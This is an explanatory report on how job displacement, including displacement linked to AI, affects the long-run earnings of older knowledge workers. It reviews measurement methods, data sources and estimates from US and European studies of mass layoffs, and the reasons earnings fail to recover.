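# Older knowledge workers and the long-run earnings costs of AI displacement

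## What counts as job displacement, and who are older knowledge workers?

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closed, moved, cut the position or lacked work, and not because of the worker's conduct. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, mainly by following people who lost long-held jobs when a firm shed much of its workforce. Many of these people earned less for a decade or more, even after finding new work, a lasting loss that economists call an earnings scar. Older job seekers are also at a disadvantage in hiring, since employers in experiments with fictitious applications have often replied less to older applicants than to younger ones.

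Experienced professionals now have the same worry, because AI systems can write, analyze and program. The evidence fits their case imperfectly. Nearly all the long-run findings come from layoffs before generative AI, and direct evidence on AI covers only a few years, so it can't yet show a ten-year loss.

### Displacement, quitting, dismissal and retirement

Displacement is the loss of a job for reasons that lie with the employer's business. This distinguishes it from quitting, which the worker chooses, and from dismissal for cause, which results from something the worker did or failed to do. It also differs from retirement, in which a worker leaves paid work or intends to.

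Official statistics do not always separate displacement from other job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* for its US survey of employers puts quits in one group and retirements in another, alongside transfers, deaths and disability. The "layoffs and discharges" group includes abolished positions and plant closings, but also firings for cause and the end of seasonal jobs, so its monthly total is not a count of displaced workers.

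The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. The agency relies on workers' own reports to count them. Someone who leaves a month before the office shuts is still included. Most of the published detail concerns long-tenured workers, who had held the lost job for at least three years. They have more to lose and change jobs less often for ordinary reasons.

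Retirement is the hardest category to separate from displacement when the people leaving are in their fifties and sixties. The *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967* bars US benefit plans from forcing people out because of age but allows voluntary early-retirement incentives. *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft offered voluntary separation to about 7 percent of its US staff, more than 8,500 people whose age and years of service added up to 70 or more. A 52-year-old with 18 years at the company would reach that total. An employment lawyer interviewed for the article linked the growing use of buyouts to employers who think they need fewer people because of AI and financial pressure. The payroll record is the same whether someone accepts because they want to retire or because they expect a layoff if they refuse.

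### Counterfactual earnings

Counterfactual earnings are what a displaced worker would have earned if the job had lasted. Nobody can observe them, so researchers estimate them from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

Suppose a financial analyst earning $100,000 is laid off, spends some months out of work and then takes a job at $85,000. Five years after the layoff, the analyst is back at $100,000, but colleagues who stayed have had raises of 3 percent a year and now earn about $116,000. A comparison with the old salary shows no loss, even though the analyst earns about $16,000 a year, or 14 percent, less than if they had kept the job, and also lost pay in each of the years between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that about 49 percent of displaced full-time workers who were back in full-time jobs in January 2026 earned at least their old pay, but that share may include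 many people in the analyst's position.

The definition that most later researchers built on comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, a study of Pennsylvania workers. In simplified notation, the loss at date *t* for a worker displaced at date *s* is

E(*y*ₜ | displaced at *s*, *I*) − E(*y*ₜ | never displaced, *I*)

where *y*ₜ is earnings, E is the expected value, and *I* is the information available about the worker some years before *s*. The early date for *I* is deliberate. A firm in trouble may cut hours or freeze pay well before it cuts staff, and a comparison that began on the day of the layoff would treat those reduced earnings as normal. Jacobson and colleagues allowed for effects up to five years ahead. They also worried that employers might pick their weaker performers for layoff, in which case part of the gap would have opened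 anyway, and so in one version of the model they gave each worker an individual earnings trend.

Comparing displaced workers with workers who are never displaced can overstate the long-run earnings losses from displacement. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, showed why with a simple hypothetical economy. Everyone earns the same wage, one worker in twenty loses a job at random each year, and all of them are back at full pay a year later. Displacement therefore does no lasting harm. But displaced workers still face the same one-in-twenty risk in later years, so their expected earnings are 95 percent of the full wage. A comparison group restricted to workers who never lose a job earns 100 percent, so the calculation shows a permanent 5 percent loss that displacement did not cause.

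In data from a long-running US household panel, the choice of comparison group greatly affected the estimated loss. Krolikowski estimated losses of around 25 percent ten years after displacement when comparing displaced workers with those who were never displaced, but below 5 percent when comparing them with workers who had only avoided displacement in the same year. The lower figure is probably too low, because losing one job makes losing another more likely, and Krolikowski's correction for this allows a loss of up to nearly 10 percent. The first comparison measures the loss relative to a secure career and the second measures it relative to escaping one layoff, so a percentage loss is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used.

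### Earnings records and household surveys

Most estimates of long-run losses come from administrative records. In the United States, state unemployment-insurance systems collect workers' quarterly earnings from employers, and the Census Bureau links these earnings to information about the firms. According to the Census Bureau's *LEHD Data*, the linked files cover over 95 percent of US employment. Researchers can use these records to follow a worker across employers for many years without relying on anyone's memory.

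Jacobson and colleagues could see in the records that a worker had left a firm, but not whether the worker had quit, been fired or been laid off. They therefore used mass layoffs, which are large falls in one employer's workforce in a short time. They singled out workers whose firm's employment, in the year after they left, was more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak, reasoning that most people who leave such a firm do so involuntarily. Later researchers kept the 30 percent threshold and usually measure the fall over about a year.

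Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, tested that reasoning by matching US earnings records from the early 2000s to a survey that asked people why they had left their jobs. Only 55 percent of those who left during a mass layoff cited the firm's distress. Many others said they had quit for another job or gave a personal reason. But departures of every kind were more common at shrinking firms than at stable ones, and the three economists used the excess to estimate that the contraction had caused about 85 percent of the exits. Someone who finds a new job just ahead of a layoff has, in effect, been displaced. Their estimate of earnings losses was also close to the one from administrative data alone, which is good support for the 30 percent rule.

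The 30 percent rule for mass layoffs misses many displaced workers. Flaaen and colleagues found that only 28 percent of the departures workers attributed to their employer's distress happened during a mass layoff. This limits the rule's use for studying AI. An insurer that drops 8 claims analysts from a staff of 400 has displaced them, but it has cut only 2 percent of its staff.

Estimates of earnings losses also depend on how a study treats people with no recorded earnings. About 20 percent of the long-tenured workers who left their firms in the Pennsylvania data never again had earnings in the state. Some had retired, moved away or started a business, and others were out of work. Jacobson and colleagues kept only people with some earnings in every calendar year. When Flaaen and colleagues included the zero earnings of people who were still looking for work, the estimated persistent loss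 roughly doubled. A 60-year-old may stop searching and call themselves retired, so the estimated loss for older workers could depend largely on whether a study counts these zeros.

The other main source is the US Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of questions added to a monthly government household survey every second January since 1984. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) gives the wording and puts the monthly sample at about 60,000 eligible households. Interviewers ask whether a person lost or left a job in the previous three calendar years because of a closure, an abolished position, insufficient work or a similar reason. Those who say yes then choose a reason from a list, and only closure, an abolished position and insufficient work count as displacement. The end of a seasonal job and the failure of one's own business do not count, so the statistics leave out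 a freelance translator whose clients have all switched to machine translation.

Interviewers also record the occupation of the lost job. The Pennsylvania earnings records included the firm's industry but not the worker's occupation, and their only other information about workers was earnings, year of birth, sex and tenure. The Supplement is therefore better for studying professionals. However, it covers only a three-year window, has no built-in comparison group of similar workers who kept their jobs, and relies on workers' memories. Flaaen and colleagues cite an earlier match of the Supplement to California records in which at most 14 percent of workers whose firms showed distress reported a displacement. People who soon found a good job may have forgotten the job loss or never thought of it as a displacement. If so, the survey makes the typical displacement look worse than it is.

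### Who is "older", and who is a knowledge worker?

There is no agreed age at which a worker becomes older. In US law, the 1967 Act protects everyone aged 40 or over, and Congress justified it partly by the trouble older workers had in regaining employment "when displaced from jobs". Researchers usually start later. The studies reviewed in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) include one that compares workers aged 51 to 65 with those under 50, and another that compares ages 55 to 64 with 35 to 44. The paper itself uses the share of an occupation's workers aged 55 or over. Some recent work sets the line as low as 35.

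The age cut-offs differ because they serve different purposes. A law against age bias has to cover workers before the age at which bias begins. Researchers studying reemployment need people close enough to retirement for age to matter, and they often have to use the age bands in which an agency publishes its data. Fifty is a reasonable default, since a person of that age may have fifteen or more working years left in which to lose earnings. Findings for one age band may not apply to another. In the Pennsylvania study, which produced the best-known estimate of long-run losses, the median displaced worker was 37 and 90 percent were between 26 and 48, so that estimate is weak evidence about people in their late fifties.

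According to the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Worker*, the management writer Peter Drucker coined the term "knowledge worker" in a 1959 book for people whose work consists of making decisions and analyzing information. The useful modern sense covers professional, managerial, technical and office work whose output is mainly information, analysis or decisions. The closest official category is "management, professional, and related occupations". In a 2025 Bureau of Labor Statistics table, it accounted for 44.2 percent of employed Americans aged 55 to 64 and 44.6 percent of those 65 and over, about 16.8 million people in total. The category includes nurses and teachers, who do much of their work in person, but leaves out secretaries and payroll clerks, who handle information all day.

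### What AI may do to an experienced professional

AI may remove the job. In the earlier example, the analyst's bank decides that software can prepare the reports and abolishes the position. This is displacement in the ordinary sense, and it can in principle appear in both kinds of data.

AI may instead lower the value of the analyst's skill while the job remains. If a colleague two years out of college can produce a comparable report with an AI system, the bank has less reason to pay for twenty years of experience. The analyst's raises stop, or the next employer offers less. The Displaced Worker Supplement does not capture this change because no one has lost a job. Stagnant pay among the analysts who stay also distorts estimates of displacement losses, because it narrows the gap between them and a displaced analyst without making the displaced analyst better off. Jacobson and colleagues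 raised a similar concern about shrinking firms, where workers who keep their jobs may also lose earnings, so they preferred a definition that did not tie the comparison to the worker's own firm.

AI may instead raise the analyst's productivity. Whether that helps the analyst depends on demand. If each of ten analysts can do a quarter more work, eight can do what ten did before, and the bank can cut two positions. If cheaper analysis brings in a quarter more business, all ten stay, and their pay may rise. The same software can therefore help one professional and displace a colleague.

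AI exposure is the extent to which AI can do or speed up the tasks in an occupation, so it is not a forecast of job loss. Manning and Aguirre use a widely cited score that rates each task by whether a language model of the GPT-4 generation could roughly double a worker's speed at it. Tasks that the model could speed up by itself count in full, and those that would need additional software count half. On this measure, interpreters and translators score 82 percent and financial and investment analysts 50 percent. The score does not account for whether employers will adopt the system, whether customers will buy more of the service, or whether new tasks will fill the hours saved. Manning and Aguirre call exposure, at best, often a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for displacement by AI. They also cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between predicted exposure and actual AI use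 across occupations, so the scores are informative about where AI will be used, but much less so about who will lose a job there. Because the scores are based on GPT-4-generation models, they probably understate what the systems of late 2026 can do.

Estimating what an experienced professional stands to lose therefore requires answering several narrower questions. How large were the losses after past mass layoffs, how long did they last, and why did pay fail to catch up? Were they worse for older workers, and did professional work offer any protection? How much of older applicants' difficulty getting hired comes from employers' discrimination? Losses may be larger when technology has eliminated the work itself than when a firm has had a bad year, and AI may prove milder or harsher than earlier technologies, so it is important to establish how AI has already affected older professionals. The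 last question is whether wage insurance (a temporary payment toward the gap between old and new pay), advance notice, cash support, retraining, job-search help or rules on hiring have reduced the losses.

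## How large are earnings losses after a mass layoff, and how long do they last?

In the first year or two after the mass layoffs that economists have studied most closely, long-tenured workers who lost their jobs typically earned 20 to 50 percent less than similar workers. Ten years after the layoff, they still earned 10 to 20 percent less by most estimates. These layoffs took place between 1980 and 2019, before employers had generative AI. Most of the samples also exclude workers over 50, so the estimates apply better to people in their thirties and forties than to a 58-year-old professional.

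### The Pennsylvania study

In 1993, Jacobson and colleagues published the study that set the method for measuring these losses. They used quarterly earnings from 1974 through 1986 for a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's wage and salary workers, and analyzed only those who had worked for the same employer since at least 1974. The job losses occurred between 1980 and 1986, so every displaced worker had at least six years of tenure, twice the minimum in the official US survey.

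The comparison group consisted of 14,028 workers who met the same tenure rule and stayed with their firm through 1986. The 9,568 who left were about five years younger on average and had earned over $2,000 a year less (in 1987 dollars) three years before leaving. A direct comparison of the two groups' pay in 1985 would therefore have exaggerated the loss. To separate the effect of losing a job from such differences, Jacobson and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

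*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + *x*ᵢₜβ + Σₖ *D*ᵏᵢₜ δₖ + εᵢₜ

- *y*ᵢₜ is the earnings of worker *i* in quarter *t*.
- αᵢ is the worker effect, a constant for each person. It absorbs everything permanent that makes one person earn more than another, such as schooling or ability.
- γₜ is the time effect, one number for each quarter. It captures what happened to everyone's pay in that quarter, for example in a recession.
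- *x*ᵢₜβ allows pay to change with age, and to do so differently for men and women.
- *D*ᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if worker *i* lost the job *k* quarters before quarter *t*, and 0 otherwise. For someone who left in the first quarter of 1982, *D*⁸ equals 1 in the first quarter of 1984. Negative values of *k* mark the quarters before the job loss.
- δₖ is the quantity of interest, the average effect of displacement on earnings *k* quarters after (or before) it happened.
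- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Economists call this an event study because it lines workers up by time since an event rather than by calendar date. Workers who lost jobs in 1981 and 1983 both contribute to the estimated loss two years after displacement. Every *D* is zero for the stayers, so their earnings show how pay normally moved over time and with age. Adding that normal movement to a displaced worker's αᵢ gives the counterfactual path.

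The sum in the equation starts 20 quarters before the job loss and ends 26 quarters after it. Earnings before that window serve as the worker's normal level. Starting this early also tests the method, because a layoff should not affect pay four or five years before it happens. Jacobson and colleagues found small effects five years before the job loss, but these disappeared when they gave each worker an individual earnings trend.

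Displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before the separation. In the last quarter before it, they earned about $1,000 less than expected. They had also drawn more unemployment benefits than the stayers in the two years before the separation, a sign of temporary layoffs. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, put the drop that followed at more than 50 percent in the near term. Pay partly recovered over the next three years and then stalled. Six years after the separation, displaced workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their earlier earnings. Jacobson and colleagues' estimate would have been nearly 50 percent smaller if they had had only one year of earlier earnings for comparison, because earnings were already depressed that year.

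Several comparisons within the data support the result. Earnings initially fell only half as much for people who left firms that were not shrinking sharply, and returned to their expected path within three to five years, as expected for a group that included many people who quit. When displaced workers were compared only with colleagues who kept their jobs at the same shrinking firm, the five-year loss was $1,200 a quarter instead of $1,500, evidently because those colleagues had lost some earnings too.

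Losses varied by location and industry. Long-term losses were about $700 a quarter larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in 1982 and 1983, than around Philadelphia, where it averaged 8.5 percent. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller if the whole state had had a labor market as strong as Philadelphia's. Five years after displacement, workers from primary metals were losing $11,200 a year and those from finance and services $2,530. The finance and services figure is the closest to an estimate for office workers, but the records did not include occupations, so it combines professionals with clerks and service staff.

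Sullivan and von Wachter later followed the Pennsylvania workers for longer, and Kodrzycki (2007) reports their updated figures in *Using Unexpected Recalls to Examine the Long-Term Earnings Effects of Job Displacement*. Those who left earned 45 percent less than those who stayed over the first three years, 25 percent less over the next four, and 18 percent less over the five after that. The gap kept narrowing after the sixth year, but slowly.

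### Losses over twenty years

Von Wachter, Song and Manchester (2011) applied the method to the whole United States, using more than 30 years of Social Security earnings records. According to Davis and von Wachter, people who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s at first earned over 30 percent less than the comparison group, and still earned 15 to 20 percent less after 20 years. Those who lost jobs in the expansion of the late 1980s did better, but their losses still took about 15 years to fade.

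Davis and von Wachter used the same records to study how earnings losses vary with the state of the economy. Their sample was men aged 50 or younger with at least three years of tenure who lost their jobs between 1980 and 2005, at firms of 50 or more employees that had shrunk by at least 30 percent over two years. The averages count men with no earnings in a year as zeros. In the first year, men who lost their jobs in recessions earned 39 percent less than before, and those who lost them in expansions earned 25 percent less. Ten to 20 years later, the losses were 15 to 20 percent for the recession group and about 10 percent for the expansion group.

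To compare whole careers, they added up the yearly losses as a present value. This is the sum that would compensate the worker if paid in full at the time of the layoff, and it counts distant losses for less because money in hand can earn interest. If *G*ₛ is the earnings gap in year *s* and *r* is the interest rate, then

PV = Σ *G*ₛ / (1 + *r*)ˢ⁻¹, summed from *s* = 1 to 20.

Davis and von Wachter set the discount rate, *r*, at 5 percent after inflation. For years 11 to 20, half of the period, they extrapolated from each group's tenth-year loss, assuming it shrank at a common rate, instead of using the group's observed losses.

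Over the 20 years, the men's lost earnings had an average present value of $77,557 in 2000 dollars, equal to 1.71 years of their earlier earnings, or 11.9 percent of what they would have earned. Women lost the equivalent of 1.5 years. Losses were larger for men laid off when unemployment was high, rising from about 1.1 years of earnings when the national rate was below 5 percent to 2.8 years when it was 8 percent or more. However, the unemployment rate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in losses across displacement years.

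### A worked example

Suppose a manager who earns $100,000 loses the job in a mass layoff, and pay in that job would have grown by 1 percent a year after inflation. The manager earns $25,000 less than the old job would have paid in the first year, $18,000 less a year in years 2 to 5, and $10,000 less a year from then on. These figures are invented, but their size follows Davis and von Wachter's estimates for job losses in expansions. The example uses steps to simplify the arithmetic, though earnings would recover more smoothly in practice.

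| Year | Earnings without the layoff | Actual earnings | Gap | Present value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $101,000 | $83,000 | $18,000 | $17,100 |
| 5 | $104,100 | $86,100 | $18,000 | $14,800 |
| 6 | $105,100 | $95,100 | $10,000 | $7,800 |
| 10 | $109,400 | $99,400 | $10,000 | $6,400 |
| 20 | $120,800 | $110,800 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The gaps add up to $247,000 over all 20 years. Their present value is about $174,000, which is 1.7 years of the old salary and about 12 percent of the uninterrupted career's present value of $1.42 million. The manager earns more than the old salary again in year 11, but continues to earn $10,000 a year less than in the uninterrupted career.

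At an interest rate of 3 percent, the present value of the loss is about $198,000. If the layoff came in a recession and the gaps were $39,000, then $25,000, then $15,000, it would be about $256,000. A manager with only ten working years left would lose about $124,000 on the original path, which is less money but a larger share of remaining earnings, about 15 percent.

### Connecticut and seven European countries

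Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) repeated the analysis with administrative records from Connecticut, where the job losses came around 2000 and the labor market was stronger. Earnings fell by more than 30 percent at first and were still down by as much as 15 percent after six years, compared with 25 percent in Pennsylvania. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who drew unemployment insurance, and they made up an unusually high share of displaced workers in Pennsylvania.

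Couch and Placzek later studied the Connecticut records again with the economist Nicholas Jolly. According to UConn Today, they found lasting earnings losses for people who lost jobs in a recession and negligible long-term losses for those who lost them in better times. Davis and von Wachter's national figures also show smaller losses in expansions, but men who lost jobs then were still about 10 percent behind after a decade or more.

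Differences between studies are hard to interpret when their methods differ, and published estimates for France alone range from 16 to 36 percent. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies one design to administrative records from seven countries, covering layoffs from the 1980s or 1990s to the 2010s in most of them. It matches workers aged 50 or under, with at least three years of tenure, who lost jobs at establishments of 50 or more employees to similar workers of the same sex and industry who did not lose a job in that year's layoffs. It follows both groups for five years and counts people without work as earning zero.

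| Country | Earnings loss after 1 year | Earnings loss after 5 years | Fall in employment after 5 years (percentage points) | Loss in daily wage after 5 years, for those in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 | 4% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 | 8% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 | 7% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 | 12% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 | 5% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 | 7% |
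| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 | 17% |

Most of the difference between north and south arises because fewer laid-off workers in the south had jobs afterward. Portuguese workers who found new jobs earned only about 5 percent less per day than the workers they were matched with, close to the Danish figure, but a far larger share of laid-off workers in Portugal had no job. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, people leaving work permanently accounted for about 75 to 80 percent of the fall in employment. Spain's figures are probably also worse because its data begin in 2007, so every Spanish layoff in the sample came during or after the financial crisis.

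Bertheau and colleagues found that differences in workers' age, pay and other observed characteristics explained little of the gap in earnings losses between countries. That leaves differences in the labor markets themselves as an explanation, though we can't tell from this comparison which feature matters. In every country, part of the wage loss came from workers moving to lower-paying employers.

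### How much of the loss did the layoff cause?

The choice of comparison group affects the estimate most. Krolikowski's US estimate of the long-run loss fell from 25 percent to somewhere between 5 and nearly 10 percent when the comparison group included people who lost jobs later. In Europe, Bertheau and colleagues found that requiring comparison workers to stay with one employer throughout could double the estimated loss. Davis and von Wachter used an intermediate group, whose members had to stay with their employer for three years from the displacement year but could leave or lose the job afterwards. Widening the group can understate the loss, because almost any layoff would look harmless when compared with the experience of people about to lose their own jobs.

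Employers also choose whom to lay off. If they choose people whose pay would have stagnated anyway, the event study counts that stagnation as a loss from displacement. The worker effect αᵢ doesn't solve this, because it removes only permanent differences. Davis and von Wachter describe a more demanding test by von Wachter, Song and Manchester, who in effect compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms, so that the employer's choice of individuals didn't affect the comparison. The estimated losses were very similar. When they also allowed pay to follow a separate course at each firm, the losses were somewhat smaller but still large and persistent. Wrongly counting people who quit as displaced is probably not a large source of error either, given the survey match by Flaaen and colleagues.

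Kodrzycki followed Massachusetts workers who lost jobs between 1992 and 1994 and enrolled in a federal program for people with little prospect of returning to their old employer. About 4 percent were unexpectedly called back, which provided a comparison group that employers had also selected for layoff. Because the program tested reading, Kodrzycki could also control for a skill that payroll records do not show. Ten years later, people who had lost their jobs for good earned 11 to 17 percent less than comparable people who had gone back. The recalled workers had also taken substantial pay cuts on their return, so this gap measures the cost of losing the job beyond the effect of the employer's troubles, and it probably understates the whole loss.

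Nearly all of this work assumes that, without the layoff, the pay of laid-off workers and the comparison group would have moved in parallel. The newest challenge to this assumption is Ishimaru (2026), *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends*, which uses German social security records for men aged 30 to 39 with vocational training and no university degree, some of whom lost long-held jobs between 2000 and 2004. Between nine years and one year before the job loss, these workers' annual pay had already slipped by about €3,400 relative to the comparison group, which makes the assumption doubtful.

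Ishimaru used pay from five and nine years before the job loss to estimate how the groups differed in two hidden traits, which together let both the level and growth of earnings vary between people. Removing the part of the gap due to those differences reduced the estimated loss five years after displacement from €8,823 to €5,851 a year. After nine years, it fell from €7,554 to €4,221, or from about 27 percent of earlier earnings to 15 percent. A version with three hidden traits gave almost the same nine-year loss.

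The cruder correction, which gives each worker a straight-line earnings trend, implausibly implied that losing a job raised earnings eight or nine years later. The same adjustment had made the estimated losses larger in Pennsylvania, so it seems unreliable. Ishimaru's correction may be too strong for mass layoffs, because the study counted a man as displaced if his job ended and he claimed unemployment benefits within 90 days, whether or not his firm was shrinking. Selection is likely to be more severe when a healthy firm lets one person go than when a failing firm closes a division.

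Nine or ten years after the job loss, Krolikowski estimates earnings losses of up to nearly 10 percent, Kodrzycki 11 to 17 percent, and Ishimaru 15 percent. These losses are well below the 25 percent that Jacobson and colleagues reported after six years, but still far from zero. Each study corrects for a different problem in a different population. Nobody has applied all the corrections to one set of records, so the fully corrected loss could be even lower.

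Another correction would raise the estimated losses. Jacobson and colleagues kept only people with some earnings in every calendar year, and the Swedish study *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) explains why this is risky. A layoff affects whether someone has a job afterward, so dropping people without one undoes the matching that made the laid-off and comparison groups comparable. It also removes the largest losses.

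## Why do earnings not recover?

Economists disagree about why earnings stay low long after a mass layoff. In Washington State, the main cause seems to be losing a job that suited the worker unusually well, while in Germany it seems to be losing an employer that paid all its staff well. Skills may also lose value outside the old occupation, new jobs may be less secure, and long service may have raised pay above what any other employer would offer. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The evidence predates generative AI, and the two main wage studies leave out anyone over 50, so any conclusion about a 55-year-old professional is an inference.

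### Fewer hours or lower hourly pay?

Most US states' payroll records leave out working hours, but Washington State collects them because they determine who qualifies for unemployment benefits. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, used Washington's records to follow 2,690 workers aged 20 to 50 who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010, after at least six years with the same employer. The comparison group was 13,290 workers who stayed with one employer through 2014. Everyone in both groups had claimed unemployment benefits at some point, though workers in the comparison group had usually done so during a short temporary layoff.

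In the quarter after the layoff, displaced workers earned about 49 percent less than expected, and shorter hours accounted for about three-quarters of the drop. Hours then mostly recovered, but hourly pay did not. Five years later, displaced workers worked about 5 percent fewer hours and earned about 11 percent less per hour, which reduced their earnings by about 15 percent. Lower hourly pay accounted for 70 percent of that loss.

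That share applies only to people who stayed in work, because Lachowska and colleagues kept only workers with some earnings in every calendar year. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, also found that lower wages accounted for much of the long-run loss in Germany. But when they counted people without work as earning zero, lost working days mattered about as much as lower wages in the long run. If a 55-year-old never works again, the entire earnings loss comes from lost hours.

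The Washington figures are also less precise for professionals. Employers who do not track salaried workers' hours report 40 a week, so a manager who moves from a 55-hour job to a 40-hour one at lower pay appears to have taken an hourly pay cut. Only about 15 percent of the displaced workers had a bachelor's degree or more.

Unemployment benefits compensate for lost hours of work, but they do little for someone who has taken a worse-paid job. In Germany, Schmieder and colleagues found that benefits replaced about 25 percent of lost earnings in the first year and almost nothing after five years. If lower pay is the lasting problem, wage insurance is better suited to it.

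### How much of the loss comes from the employer?

Some employers pay all their workers more than other employers would pay the same people. In 1999, the economists Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced what is now the standard method for measuring this employer wage premium, which uses the wage changes of people who switch employers. If people who move from an insurer to a bank gain 10 percent on average, and people who move the other way lose 10 percent, then the bank's premium is about 10 percent higher. Lachowska and colleagues built on this method in four steps.

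1. They estimated every employer's premium from 22.9 million yearly records of Washington workers, with the equation ln *w* = α + ψ + θ + *u*. Here *w* is hourly pay, α is the pay level that a worker carries from job to job, ψ is the employer's premium, θ is the effect of the calendar year and *u* is the remainder. They left out the displaced workers and the comparison group, so that the layoffs themselves could not affect the premiums.
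2. They assigned each displaced worker the old employer's premium before the layoff and the new employer's premium after it. An event study like the one for Pennsylvania then gave the average fall in the premium.
3. They calculated how well each worker had fitted each employer. They removed the effects of calendar year and length of service from the worker's pay, averaged the rest over the whole time with that employer, and subtracted the worker's own pay level and the employer's premium. The result, μ, is the match effect, meaning how much more this person earned at this employer than either one's general pay level would predict.
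4. They subtracted the lost premium and the lost match from the total fall in hourly pay. They call the rest, *d*, the direct effect of displacement. It includes lost seniority, skills useful only at the old firm, and any stigma from having lost a job.

The change in a displaced worker's pay is therefore

Δln *w* = Δψ + Δμ + *d*

Five years after the layoff, the lost premium accounted for 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay, the lost match for 57 percent and the direct effect for 26 percent. For someone earning $100,000 whose hours did not change, the average fall would be about $10,900 a year, made up of $1,900 from the premium, $6,200 from the match and $2,800 from the direct effect.

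The premium matters so little because most displaced workers did not move to a lower-premium group of employers. Lachowska and colleagues divided employers into fifths by premium and found that, two years after losing their jobs, 70 percent of displaced workers were in the same fifth or a higher one. They usually took a pay cut anyway. Workers whose new employer paid the same premium as the old one could expect to earn about 16 percent less per hour. The 30 percent who moved to a lower fifth lost more, and the premium explained nearly two-thirds of their loss.

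Lachowska and colleagues suggest that long-tenured workers had stayed so long because their jobs suited them unusually well, and that an equally good match takes a long time to find. The loss from giving up a good match did not shrink over the five years. If they are right, a 55-year-old financial analyst with 20 years at one bank has a lot to lose and perhaps ten years to find a job that fits as well. Retraining would help little, because the analyst's skills are intact. Moving the analyst to another post at the bank, or giving enough notice for a careful search, would help more.

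The match effect, however, is a residual that includes anything that kept one person's pay high at one employer. Because the calculation does not account for occupation, an analyst who became a clerk at an equally generous bank would appear to have lost a good match, when the loss actually came from changing occupation.

### Why Germany gives a different answer

Schmieder and colleagues used a similar method on social security records for West German men aged 24 to 50 who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Their daily wages fell by 8 to 9 percent at first, and the loss shrank slowly to about 6 percent. The premiums paid by the men's employers were about 6 percent lower after the layoffs and hardly recovered in 15 years. Lower premiums explained roughly 75 percent of the average wage loss, compared with about 15 percent in the equivalent calculation for Washington. Men who had worked for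 the lowest-paying fifth of these employers lost no premium and had no lasting wage loss, while those from the top fifth lost more than 10 percent of their pay.

Fackler, Mueller and Stegmaier (2018), in *Explaining Wage Losses after Job Displacement*, also found that lost premiums explained much of the wage loss in Germany, and that people who had worked for larger employers lost more. However, Lachowska and colleagues cite a study of Ohio records that found only a minor role for premiums, so Washington is not the only state with this result.

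Differences in how workers moved between high- and low-paying employers account for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the gap between the German and Washington results. German men had more often lost jobs at high-paying employers. When Schmieder and colleagues recalculated the German result using Washington's proportions of moves, the share that premiums explained fell from 75 to about 50 percent. Applying the German proportions to Washington raised its share from 15 to just over 30 percent.

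Displaced workers in Washington often lost pay even when they moved to a higher-paying employer, while those in Germany who did the same usually gained. Schmieder and colleagues point to the unusually deep 2008 recession and the weak job market after it, which may have forced people in Washington to accept poor offers. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that formal occupational training in Germany makes a worker's value depend less on one job. Neither group tested its explanation. If training is the reason, a certified accountant may fare more like the German workers than a manager who mostly knows one company would.

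Lost premiums probably matter less for well-paid professionals in either country. In Germany, the men whose own pay level was highest lost hardly any premium, while lower-paid men leaving the same establishments lost more. A 55-year-old analyst would lose much this way only if their old bank paid far more than its competitors. In that case, the most useful help would be getting them quickly to another high-paying employer. German men who found a job at once lost about 5 percent of their wages, and most of that loss faded. Those who were out of work for one to three months lost about 10 percent and were still about 6 percent behind after five years. Moving to lower-paying employers explained about half of the link between time out of work and lost pay.

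### Lost skills and lower-paid occupations

Specific skills are worth more in one firm or occupation than elsewhere. A bank analyst, for example, knows the bank's data systems and its clients' habits, which is worth little to a competitor. The analyst also knows how to value a company, a skill any bank would pay for but a school or a retailer would not. Firm-specific skills lose their value in any layoff, but occupational skills lose value only if the worker changes occupation.

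Huckfeldt (2022), in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, found that the earnings losses fall mainly on people who move to a lower-skilled occupation. Part of the evidence comes from 24,920 people in the Displaced Worker Supplement for 1984 to 2018 who had lost one full-time job and found another. Huckfeldt estimates that white male college graduates with average experience who lost a job in an expansion earned about 5 percent less per week if they stayed in their occupation, and about 17 percent less if they moved to a lower-paid one. Those who moved to a higher-paid occupation lost no more than those who stayed. About 27 percent of this group had moved to a lower-paid occupation. The move was rarely temporary, since people interviewed more than two years after the layoff were about as likely to be in lower-paid work as those interviewed sooner.

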